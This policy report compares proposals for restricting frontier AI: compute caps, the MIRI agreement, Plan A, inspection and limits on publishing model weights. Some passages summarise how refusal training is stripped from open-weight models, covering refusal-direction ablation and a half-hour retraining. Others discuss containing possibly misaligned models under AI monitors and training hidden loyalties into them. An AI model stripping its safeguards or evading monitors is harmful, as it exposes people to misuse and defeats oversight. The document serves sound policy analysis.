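# Policy packages for restricting frontier AI development: limits on open weights, inspection and enforcement, and compute collateral

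## Why governments might restrict frontier AI, and the terms needed

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Since 2025, several research groups have drafted packages of rules that would stop or slow its development, usually by agreement between the United States and China. The packages combine limits on the computing power used to build a model, limits on publishing finished models, inspection of chips and datacentres, and penalties for cheating. The two most complete are a draft agreement published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit in California, and Plan A, proposed in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. No government has adopted either.

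The packages are aimed mainly at superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Chess programs have beaten every human player for decades, but they are not superintelligences because they can only play chess. A single superintelligent system would outdo the best chemist at chemistry and the best diplomat at negotiation. The term also has a much broader official meaning, so official talks on "super intelligence" may concern ordinary chatbots. In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments agreed to refer to AI in general as "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, according to the White House statement summarised in Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

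### Compute, training and weights

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models, and the chips that supply it. The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers. A chip like Nvidia's H200 can do roughly 10^15 of these a second at the precision common in AI work. Ten thousand such chips, running for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40 percent of their top speed, would do

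10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

If a rule caps training runs at some number of FLOP, an inspector checks it with a sum of this sort.

Training creates or changes a model by processing an enormous amount of text and, at each step, slightly adjusting the numbers inside the model, called weights, to improve its predictions. Inference is running the finished model, for instance when someone asks a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet formula. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per weight for every token (a fragment of text, a bit shorter than a word), and inference takes about two. So a model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of training text needs around 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and a 500-token answer from it needs around 10^14. The rule is rough, and it fits newer designs less well because many of them use only some of their weights on each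 token.

On those figures, one training run uses as much compute as sixty billion answers. A service with a billion users who each ask three questions a day would use that much in twenty days. A datacentre that trains models and one that serves customers can draw similar amounts of power and hold the same chips, which makes it hard to ban the first and permit the second.

Weights pose a different difficulty. Stored at two bytes each, 100 billion weights make a 200-gigabyte file, which fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. Anyone who has the file can run the model or alter it, for example by retraining it to stop refusing requests for help with weapons. A model whose weights anyone can download is called an open-weight model, and its developer cannot recall the copies.

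### The harms in question, and who expects them

The packages address four risks, and people who take one seriously may well dismiss another.

Loss of control is the most disputed risk. Developers shape a model's aims by rewarding outputs they like, and hope it learns what they meant. If it learns something else and is more capable than its overseers, they may be unable to correct it. Many people who worry about this expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research to improve AI and progress becomes so fast that there is little time to notice mistakes. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), think catastrophe is close to certain with present methods. AI researchers as a group are far less sure. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 of them in late 2023. Between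 38 and 51 percent, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, but about two thirds thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the opposing case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. They also distinguish capability from power. They argue that a very capable system controls only what people and institutions let it control, and that those institutions can adapt. If they are right, rules based on the prospect of superintelligence would do harm by concentrating AI in fewer hands and giving society less practice at coping with it. The disagreement is therefore partly about how capable AI will become and partly about how fast capability turns into control over the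 world, and benchmark scores cannot settle the second question.

Concern about misuse, meaning people using a model to do harm, doesn't depend on such a theory. People might use a model to break into computer networks or design a pathogen, for example. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent already speaks of "dangerous" Chinese models being used for cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent has an incentive to disparage a competitor, but few people doubt that some misuse happens. They disagree about how bad it could get and whether defenders gain as much from the same tools.

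War between rivals could come about in two ways. A government that believed its rival was close to superintelligence might attack before the rival built it, or military AI might start or widen a fight that no one chose. Washington and Beijing both consider such accidents worth discussing. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said one purpose of the two countries' talks was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

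The last risk is concentration of power. A company or government with sole control of a superintelligence might no longer need the cooperation of workers, soldiers or voters, and that need has historically been a large part of what restrains rulers. But regulation strong enough to stop everybody else from building such a system would also give a great deal of power to whoever enforces it, and opponents of international rules tend to begin with this objection. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, describes the outcome to avoid as "a globalist scheme of control" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

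### Why rules usually start with chips

Building an AI model takes data, algorithms, compute, and people to put them together. Anyone can copy data, algorithms and finished weights at almost no cost, but chips are physical objects. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) bases the standard argument for controlling AI through compute on this difference, and names four properties that make such control workable.

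Compute is detectable because frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips in one place, with a large power supply. A hundred thousand current chips, with their servers and cooling, draw more than 100 megawatts, about as much as a small city, which is hard to hide from satellites or grid operators.

Computing power is excludable, meaning that one party can deny it to another. The US government is now restricting China's access. The H200, which Bessent describes as Nvidia's second-tier chip, is the most advanced one that Chinese buyers can get under licence. In the week of the November summit in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department also tightened the rules on overseas datacentres where Chinese firms rent computing power, AsiaOne reported. A firm that cannot import a chip may still be able to log in to one abroad, so it is easier to keep chips out of a country than to stop firms there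 from using them remotely.

Compute is quantifiable. Chips have known speeds and run for measurable lengths of time, so the multiplication shown earlier gives a usable estimate of what a cluster could have trained. Nobody has a comparable way to measure how clever an algorithm is.

Few firms make advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan fabricates them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print their finest features. A government that can influence those three companies can affect the supply of most of the world's new AI compute without inspecting datacentres. It is unclear how long this will last. Bessent told CNBC that China has ordered few H200s because it is building its own chip industry, which he thinks is "probably many years behind". He defends the export controls, so he would be expected to say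 this. If China does catch up, a regime that works through three Western-aligned firms will lose much of its reach and will need China's consent to regain it.

Sastry and colleagues group the possible uses of this leverage into three kinds: seeing who is building what (through a registry of chips, for example), steering who gets compute, and enforcing prohibitions. Enforcement could go as far as physical limits on connecting chips to one another or a requirement that several parties approve a risky training run. The researchers don't recommend all of these measures, and say they disagree about which, if any, would be desirable.

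They also acknowledge problems with compute controls. Better algorithms steadily reduce the compute that a given ability requires. If efficiency doubled every year, a cap of 10^25 FLOP would, after three years, allow a model that would have taken 8 × 10^25 FLOP at the start. Regulators therefore have to keep lowering the cap or accept that it only delays more capable models. Caps also miss some narrow models, for instance in biology, that may be dangerous with very little compute. Controls give people a reason to smuggle chips or develop substitutes, and monitoring can expose private data and commercial secrets. To prevent the worst of that exposure, they propose regulating only industrial-scale computing, which seems sensible while frontier models still require it.

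### The race problem

A developer that thinks frontier AI is dangerous can still have a reason to build it quickly. If it stops and its competitors don't, the dangerous system will be built at nearly the same time, and someone less careful may own it. All developers can reason this way at once, including those that would prefer a slower pace.

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has delayed pretraining, the long first phase of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on 30 November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The company wanted the time for security and for alignment, the work of making a model's aims match its developers' intentions. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research has continued. Days later the AI Futures Project published *Reacting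 to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, in which its forecasters' median estimate was that the delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by two to three days.

Each day that Anthropic holds back during the six weeks gains the world between one and two hours. Much of the shortfall arises because the other leading developers carry on, as does most of Anthropic's own research. The estimate comes from a model with debatable assumptions, and from an organisation whose own plan relies on the premise that companies can't fix this alone. It also leaves out any effect on the safety of Anthropic's next model, which was the stated purpose of the six weeks. But even if the estimate is five times too low, the total delay would be only ten to fifteen days.

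Governments are in the same position with higher stakes. Bessent told CNBC in November that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against Chinese models, and officials in Beijing could easily make the same argument about American ones. An agreement to slow down together would remove that reason for hurrying, provided each side could tell whether the other was complying. This need for verification is the main reason the packages cover chips and inspectors at such length.

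### Where diplomacy stands

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The current dialogue runs through their trade negotiators. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent discussed AI for the first time in that channel at talks in New York in September 2026, according to the Chinese state television report *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (央视新闻). Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington within days. The White House then announced a standing "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet next by November, and a channel for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other, but did not define an incident. Kratsios immediately set a limit, writing that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

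By 2 October, Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and had instead announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six large American technology companies, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). That month, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by 玉渊谭天, a social-media account linked to Chinese state television, proposed an agenda for the November talks. The two sides would first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, then settle which incidents each must report, how soon, and what happens to a side that fails to report. American expectations were more modest, with Bessent speaking of exchanging good practice on testing advanced models before release.

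Trump and Xi agreed on little about AI when they met in Shenzhen on November 19, during the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit. Afterwards Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. The Chinese account, carried by Xiong (2026) in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, mentions no military agreement. In it, Xi asked for coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to stay under human control, and Trump named super intelligence as an area for cooperation, along with farm products and energy. Trump also used the visit to reject global regulation of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, found that the disputes over chips and export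 controls were unresolved.

It is unclear whether the dialogue held its November round. Gilad Abiri's opinion article in Caixin on 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), reported no result from it. Abiri argued that the dialogue should next cover what developers must do before they release a powerful system, because an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong. Nothing the two governments have announced limits a training run or lets either count the other's chips. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

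Britain says it wants to go further. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, in a statement from his office titled *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He plans to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. If the independent checks involved outside inspectors, they would be closer to the drafted packages than anything Washington and Beijing have agreed. But the G20 works by consensus, and Stan noted in September that the United States had already asked it not to govern AI.

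## What the main packages forbid and permit

Four designs cover most of the range of current proposals. The oldest is the draft in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the MIRI agreement, with a commentary on each article. *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation* (Leahy and Alfour) gives the position of ControlAI, a campaign group that wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence. Plan A, published as the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, is a year-by-year story of how a deal between the United States and China could go, and has no legal text.

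| | Who must join | Training banned | Existing models | Research | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 treaty | Any two countries | Above 10^24 FLOP, and any human-level AI | Illegal if above the cap | No ban | When a new agency has compelling evidence of safety |
| MIRI agreement | US and China, then as many others as possible | Above 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 for retraining an existing model | Legal to run | Ban on work that leads towards superintelligence or weakens verification | No date; possibly decades |
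| ControlAI | An unspecified "critical mass" | Superintelligence; no FLOP figure | Legal, with regulation | Key techniques count as something to regulate | No date |
| Plan A | US and China, then others as near-observers | Anything above a shared ceiling on ability | Legal, in monitored datacentres | Nearly all public | Around 2040 |

### The 2023 compute cap

Andrea Miotti wrote the treaty at Conjecture, a London AI company, and later founded ControlAI. Countries that ratified it would ban developing, deploying, transferring, possessing or using any AI system above 10^24 FLOP. Between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP, developers and users would have to show that they follow safeguards such as outside audits and formal risk assessments. A separate clause bans human-level AI and superintelligence regardless of how much compute they use.

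The treaty covers possession and use, so it applies to models that already exist. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, according to MIRI's *Summary* of its own agreement. That is over ten times the treaty's cap, and the treaty has no exemption for older systems. A country that ratified it would have had to take GPT-4 away from users, which is hard to imagine any government doing in 2023.

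The treaty's threshold for taking effect, on the other hand, is too low. It enters into force 60 days after the second ratification, so two states with no AI industry could trigger it while every other country kept developing AI. The treaty also doesn't restrict research. Miotti expected better algorithms to make the cap too loose, so the treaty provides for a conference in Geneva, at least once a year, to review the cap. The members would also negotiate to create an international agency, which could lift the moratorium once it had compelling evidence that it could build the prohibited systems safely.

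### The MIRI agreement

The MIRI agreement has the same headline cap of 10^24 FLOP but would start with the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. They would be the first members of an Executive Council that acts only by consensus, so either could block any change. The two would try to bring in every other country, and members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries that stayed out. A technical body under the council would make daily decisions.

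The text sets four limits:

- The Strict Threshold is 10^24 FLOP. Training runs above it are illegal.
- The Strict Post-training Threshold is 10^23 FLOP. It applies to training that comes after a model's first, general phase, and to any further training of a model that existed before the agreement.
- The Monitored Threshold is 10^22 FLOP. Runs above it need reporting and approval.
- A "covered chip cluster" is a set of connected or neighbouring AI chips with a capacity "greater than 16 H100-equivalents". Owners must keep such clusters in declared datacentres. One H100-equivalent is 990 TFLOP/s (990 trillion operations a second) in FP16, a format that stores each number in 16 bits.

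Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but they limit training compute because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They chose a cap of 10^24 FLOP because they think models trained with that much compute are safe with the algorithms of mid-2025, and because it leaves some room for those algorithms to improve. Developers have already exceeded it with models such as DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model that took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. By the six-FLOP rule of thumb, the cap would allow a model with 40 billion weights to train on 4 trillion tokens.

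A developer training a model with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP must open its code and data to review and get written approval from two on-site inspectors, one American and one Chinese. The code may use only techniques from an approved list. Training below 10^22 FLOP has no oversight. The technical body can also exempt work it considers safe, such as self-driving cars and medical tools, even above the Strict Threshold. The limits apply to each training run. The articles have no rule on whether several runs on one model count as one, though inspectors could refuse the second.

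People could keep using existing models. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had taken more than 10^24 FLOP to train, and anyone could download the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues concluded that governments could not stop people from running those models but could stop them from making large changes to them, which is why the cap on post-training is lower.

This leniency rests on a judgement from August 2025 that existing models didn't obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence just by running. According to the commentary, once a model can do much of the work of AI research, governments will have to police inference as well as training, which is more intrusive and may not be possible. The 2025 judgement is already dated. Leahy and Alfour say developers now use AI for a majority of software tasks. The agreement would let people keep running any model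 that exists when it takes effect, so that permission becomes riskier the longer governments wait.

The agreement has no end date. A country may leave with twelve months' notice, but it must give up or disable its covered clusters and its chipmaking equipment during that time. Scher and colleagues suggest that the restrictions might end when alignment researchers have a years-long record of solving problems and broadly agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence. They also want strong controls on misuse by then, and a single, globally monitored project to build it. They think a five-year pause would reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.

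### What an undeclared cluster could train

The cluster limit works by making illegal training slow. The time a cluster needs is

T = C / (N × P × u),

where C is the capped number of FLOP, N the number of chips, P the peak speed of each chip in FLOP per second, and u the share of that speed the cluster achieves. The rule covers clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, so someone could own exactly 16 without declaring them. At half of peak speed, these would reach the Strict Threshold in

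T = 10^24 / (16 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.5) ≈ 1.26 × 10^8 seconds,

or four years. Scher and colleagues arrive at two years because they assume training with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast. An owner can't escape the cap by using the shorter format, since the agreement counts the operations in whichever way gives the higher total.

On the two-year assumption, the same 16 chips would pass the Monitored Threshold in 7.3 days and the post-training limit in 73 days. The cluster rule therefore makes it hard to train a large new model in secret, but does little to stop a group from downloading an open-weight model and secretly training it past the legal limit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares such a cluster to what a well-funded university laboratory has.

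Cheats could also pool their chips. Ten undeclared clusters of 16, if they worked together without loss, would cut the time needed to reach 10^24 FLOP from two years to 73 days. The agreement treats chips as one cluster if they share a site, have links faster than 25 gigabits a second between machines, or run a job together over any network. Pooling is therefore illegal, but an inspector would have to notice it. A datacentre with 100,000 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in less than three hours. Occasional visits couldn't catch that, and the agreement provides for continuous monitoring.

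### ControlAI's conditional ban

ControlAI distinguishes superintelligence from its "precursors", meaning the chips, tools, techniques and existing AI systems needed to build it. Leahy and Alfour think a country should ban superintelligence even if it acts alone, because no government benefits from having a system on its territory that could overthrow it. But armies, scientists and companies all use precursors, and a country that gave them up by itself would be weaker than its rivals. ControlAI therefore wants limits on precursors to take effect only after a critical mass of participants has joined.

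For the same reason, it opposes a ban on new datacentres in the United States. Companies could build abroad, or put the money into better algorithms for the datacentres they already have. Leahy and Alfour cite an estimate by Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI, that GPT-2, an early language model, may have cost $43,000 to train in 2019, while an equivalent now costs about $73. Cheaper computing presumably explains part of this nearly 600-fold fall.

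The condition is a good answer to the fear of going first, but the article doesn't specify how many countries make a critical mass or whether China must be one of them. A ban on superintelligence is also hard to apply in time, because a training run that will produce one may look much like any other large run until it is over. The MIRI agreement avoids this problem by treating unauthorised development beyond its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended. ControlAI would need a comparable rule, and would then face the same arguments over numerical limits as the other packages.

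### Plan A and the capability ceiling

Plan A would permit far more new AI than the MIRI agreement, and it plans for superintelligence to be built later. In the scenario, the United States and China reach their deal in 2029. The AI Futures Project says superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the deal. Large-scale AI research and development stops for about six months, and in 2030 the two governments have enough monitoring in place to restart it.

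In the Plan A scenario, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek train new models from the early 2030s in datacentres that both the US and Chinese governments can audit. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario but speaks only for himself, describes the main rule as a ceiling on capabilities. The two countries raise it together and by the same amount, so neither gains on the other. People anywhere can use the resulting models, but Plan A forbids publishing their weights. Other countries accept the rules in return for datacentres, access to AI and a share of the wealth it creates, but they have little real say.

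In the mid-2030s the ceiling stops rising, at about the level of the best human experts. Companies then run millions or billions of copies of these models, and many of the copies work on alignment. Around 2040, if people are very sure that the systems are aligned, governments give them the final say over a few matters, such as launching nuclear weapons, while people still decide ordinary policy. Superintelligence comes soon afterwards. Alexander says that last step happens quickly to keep the story moving. If the AI systems advised waiting until 2100, he thinks people should wait.

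Alexander would let models become so capable before stopping mainly because he thinks the deal probably won't last. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, lapsed in 2026 after Russia had suspended it, and the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. If the deal collapsed after a halt that had produced nothing, the world would be back in a race. He also expects some cheating. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could miss 1.5 percent of existing chips, and that a hidden project using them would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. Meanwhile, chips and algorithms would keep improving until a university's computers were enough to train something dangerous. Alexander adds that a long delay also prolongs other dangers that advanced AI might help reduce, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war.

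MIRI's researchers want to stop much earlier, before any model can automate AI research. They doubt that human-level models could solve alignment quickly, and a more capable model that could do so would be more dangerous to create. They also doubt that such models would be trustworthy, or that people could get honest work from them if they weren't. Plan A accepts that its models might be misaligned. It relies on containing them in guarded datacentres with narrow outgoing connections, where other AI systems watch everything the models do and people constantly try to break the security. Alexander concedes that this wouldn't contain a superintelligence. The most important technical disagreement between the two plans is probably whether it would contain a very large number of expert-level systems for five or ten years, which nobody has tested at anything near that scale.

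A ceiling on ability is also harder to apply than a cap on FLOP. An inspector can work out the size of a run before it starts, but can only measure what the model can do once training is under way. Developers could overshoot the ceiling, and the two governments could disagree in good faith about a test result. But the ceiling limits the abilities people are worried about, and it doesn't go out of date when algorithms improve.

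The AI Futures Project also describes a stricter alternative, Plan S, which would ban all AI research and development that needs a lot of compute. People could still use existing models, but companies could not train new ones at scale. Plan S resembles the MIRI agreement and is simpler to verify than Plan A, because inspectors would only check that large-scale development had stopped and would not need to see anyone's algorithms. Its weakness is that covert projects matter more, because legal models would not keep improving as they would under Plan A. A small hidden project that continued for ten years might overtake them all.

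### Banning research or publishing it

Because better algorithms weaken any cap on compute, every package needs a policy on research. The MIRI agreement restricts work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also covers methods for training across scattered sites, advances in chip manufacturing, and faster or more efficient AI chip designs. Officials would divide this work into controlled research, which could continue under monitoring, and banned research, which nobody could fund, teach or publish. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would stay legal.

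Scher and colleagues say they dislike restricting research but see no alternative. By the estimate they use, the compute needed for a given ability has fallen about threefold a year. After three more years at that rate, an ability that once took 10^24 FLOP would take 3.7 × 10^22, which 16 undeclared H100s could supply in 27 days. If the trend continued, inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers, which might be impossible and which Scher and colleagues consider wrong in any case. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the 2017 design behind most current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress. Someone might also find an approach unlike present neural networks that needs far less compute from the start.

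The closest American precedents are only partly reassuring. Since 1946, US law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, but the courts have never settled whether that is constitutional. In 1979 the government dropped its best-known case, against the magazine *The Progressive*, before the Supreme Court could rule. The government also controlled encryption as if it were a weapon until 1996, but by then people around the world were already using strong encryption. Frontier AI involves fewer people. The MIRI researchers estimate that the top companies employ about 5,000, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical, but they admit that a handful of people with ordinary computers could pursue a new approach unnoticed. A ban would also slow some of the work it is supposed to make time for, because methods that make a model follow instructions better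 often make it more capable too.

Plan A would make nearly all AI research public almost immediately, including code, algorithms and experiment records. Model weights and some of the training data would stay locked inside the datacentres. Anyone could rent computing time there and experiment on the newest models.

The main argument for this is that companies can now keep a better algorithm secret and get ahead, so they all keep looking for one, even in directions they consider dangerous. For example, many current models work through problems in written steps, which lets overseers check for bad intentions, and many researchers want to preserve this. Each company still has an incentive to explore reasoning that people can't read, in case a rival does so first. If every rival could see and copy the result immediately, much of that incentive would disappear.

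Publication would also help outsiders check the companies. Officials now depend heavily on advice from the firm that built a model to judge whether it is safe. If the records were public, academics and competitors could look for mistakes or broken rules, and a company would find it hard to train a hidden loyalty into its models. Smaller firms could also catch up, which would reduce the danger of one company or country controlling the best AI.

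Full transparency would also let covert projects read the research. The AI Futures Project's very rough guess is that about two thirds of algorithmic progress would leak, compared with 14 percent if researchers had to stay inside sealed sites. It accepts this because it fears badly informed regulation more than it fears covert projects. Under its plan, regulators could also forbid particular algorithmic methods, and would try to make most improvement come from larger training runs, which they can count.

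Publication may not remove the incentive to race, though. Google's researchers published the transformer, and companies then raced faster than before. The first company to use a new method can also win customers during the months its rivals need to copy it.

The more serious objection is that published algorithms will eventually need little compute. Suppose that in 2030 a dangerous model takes 10^27 FLOP to train. If algorithms kept becoming three times as efficient each year, an equally capable model would take about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP by 2037, which 16 H100s could supply in eleven months. The earliest date in Plan A for anyone to be ready for superintelligence is three years after that. If regulators slowed progress so that efficiency tripled only every two years, training would not become this easy until 2044.

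Small groups might not benefit from the whole trend. Some improvements work only in very large training runs, and others depend on huge collections of training tasks that are hard to copy. Finding new methods also often takes large experiments, which the deal would control. This reply is reasonable for refinements of present methods but much weaker for a new kind of learning algorithm that someone discovers on a few chips.

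Nobody can withdraw an algorithm once it is published, so a halt of unlimited length, such as MIRI's, seems to require some restriction on research, which governments can relax later. Plan A can work with open publication only if its deal achieves its purpose in about a decade and its regulators hold algorithmic progress well below the historical rate.

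## How limits on releasing model weights work

Publishing a model's weights is as permanent as publishing an algorithm, and it gives away more. Anyone who downloads the weights has the finished model and doesn't need the data, chips and long training run it takes to produce one from an algorithm. The leading American developers mostly keep their weights on their own servers and sell access through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send questions and receive answers.

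The *International AI Safety Report 2026* places release options on a scale from fully closed to fully open source. It notes that most models called "open source" are only open-weight, because their developers withhold the training code and data. Limits on release focus on the weights because the weights alone are enough to run or modify a model.

### What a developer gives up by publishing

The US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so in June 2026 it switched both models off for all its customers worldwide, as Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. The developer of an open-weight model can't switch it off for every user.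 It can't take back the copies or make their owners install a safety update, as the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) explains.

The safeguards on a downloaded model are also easy to remove. A model learns to refuse dangerous requests late in its training, and this training changes the model only superficially. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues found that a single pattern of internal activity controlled refusal in each of the 13 open chat models they examined. When they erased the pattern, the models answered harmful requests and kept most of their other abilities. In *Badllama 3* (2024), Volkov removed the safety training from a model with 70 billion weights in half an hour on a single chip. Companies that host their own models can separately filter questions and answers, but people who run their own copy can leave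 the filters off.

Caps on training compute don't help here. Suppose someone retrains a model with 100 billion weights on 10 million tokens of harmful examples. By the six-FLOP rule of thumb, that takes

6 × 10^11 × 10^7 = 6 × 10^18 FLOP,

which is more than a thousand times below the level at which the MIRI agreement requires any reporting. Sixteen H100s, the most anyone could own without declaring them, would finish in about 13 minutes. A government that wants safeguards to last therefore has to act before the weights are public.

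A company that sells access can also watch for misuse and close accounts, which nobody can do for copies running on private machines. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) adds that people may find ways to make a model much more capable after its release than it was when its developer tested it. Some of these methods, such as writing better instructions or connecting the model to other software, involve no training. The MIRI agreement counts only processes that change a model's weights as training, so its caps wouldn't apply to those methods.

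### The forms a limit can take

| Limit | Who acts | What triggers it | Weights already public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban above a threshold | Governments, by law or treaty | Training compute or a test score above a set figure | Remain in circulation, even if possession becomes illegal |
| Test before release | The developer or a regulator | A plan to publish a model | Unaffected |
| Staged or licensed access | The developer, perhaps under a regulator | Each request for access, or each widening of it | Unaffected |
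| Export control | A trade ministry | Sending weights abroad or to a foreigner | Usually exempt |
| Duties on hosting sites | The companies that store or run models | An upload, or a notice from a regulator | Sites can delete their own copies only |

A ban on releasing weights can use a compute threshold or a capability threshold, with the same trade-offs as a limit on training. *Superintelligence Strategy* uses a capability threshold and calls it irresponsible to publish the weights of a model that can create weapons of mass destruction. Capability is harder to test when weights are open, because testers must account for what an attacker could turn the model into.

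Plan A has the simplest ban of the main packages, since developers may not publish the weights of any new model. The MIRI agreement intervenes earlier, by preventing the training of models that would be dangerous to publish. Scher and colleagues hope to avoid controls on inference, which would have to extend to undeclared computers if the weights of such a model were already public.

Regulators could instead decide case by case. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a "release gate", where a regulator reviews independent test results before authorising a high-risk model. If the results are poor, the regulator can ask for more tests, more safeguards or further training on different data. This design suits hosted models because a filter on the developer's server counts as a safeguard. For open weights, the regulator would have to ignore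 such filters and test a version of the model with its refusals removed.

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested how well the model resisted tampering. On questions about the practical know-how and troubleshooting behind biological threats, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot, two Chinese developers, did about as well at the time. The best models, open and closed, came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

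Those numbers can support either releasing the model or withholding it. In absolute terms, the model is close to expert level on a dangerous subject, and anyone can now download it. But releases are usually judged by marginal risk, meaning how much they add to what people can already do with other models and tools. The *International AI Safety Report* describes a high-level consensus in favour of this standard. By that measure, gpt-oss-120b added little. However, every release raises the baseline for the next one. If each developer publishes a model slightly better than the best one available, all of them can pass while the total danger keeps growing.

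Staged access is meant to reveal problems while the developer can still hold back the weights from more people. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes between February and November 2019 and looked for misuse between releases. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a more formal version, with tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety and the risk in each setting. Developers can widen access later but can't narrow it once the weights are out, so one careless or dishonest recipient can end the process by leaking them. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA weights to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them for anyone to download. Licence terms also offer little protection against dishonest recipients, since the threat of a lawsuit will worry a company but probably not a criminal.

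As a backstop, a regulator could require hosting sites to check uploads against a list of forbidden models. Most people get open models from a few large sites, such as Hugging Face. A site can recognise an exact copy by its digital fingerprint, but any retraining changes the fingerprint. Developers can also avoid these sites, as the French company Mistral did in 2023 when it published weights through BitTorrent, a system in which users pass pieces of a file to one another.

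Duties on the companies that run models may work better, at least for the largest models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has nearly 3 trillion weights. Even compressed to half a byte each, they would take up almost 1,500 gigabytes, or the memory of about 19 H100s. Few people own that much hardware, so most users have to rent it or pay a company to run the model for them, and the companies providing either service could look for misuse. But Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that other open models are small enough to run on a personal device. The approach doesn't work for those models, because users can run them without going through a company.

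### Rules on weights in the United States, Europe and China

The Biden administration first applied US export controls to model weights in January 2025, in its last week in office. The rule covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. It exempted open weights, whose benefits the Commerce Department judged to outweigh their risks at the time. It also exempted any closed model weaker than the best open one, so each stronger open release could have removed the controls on some closed models. A developer would have needed a licence to send a covered model's weights to a customer in Brazil, but not to publish them openly. On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule.

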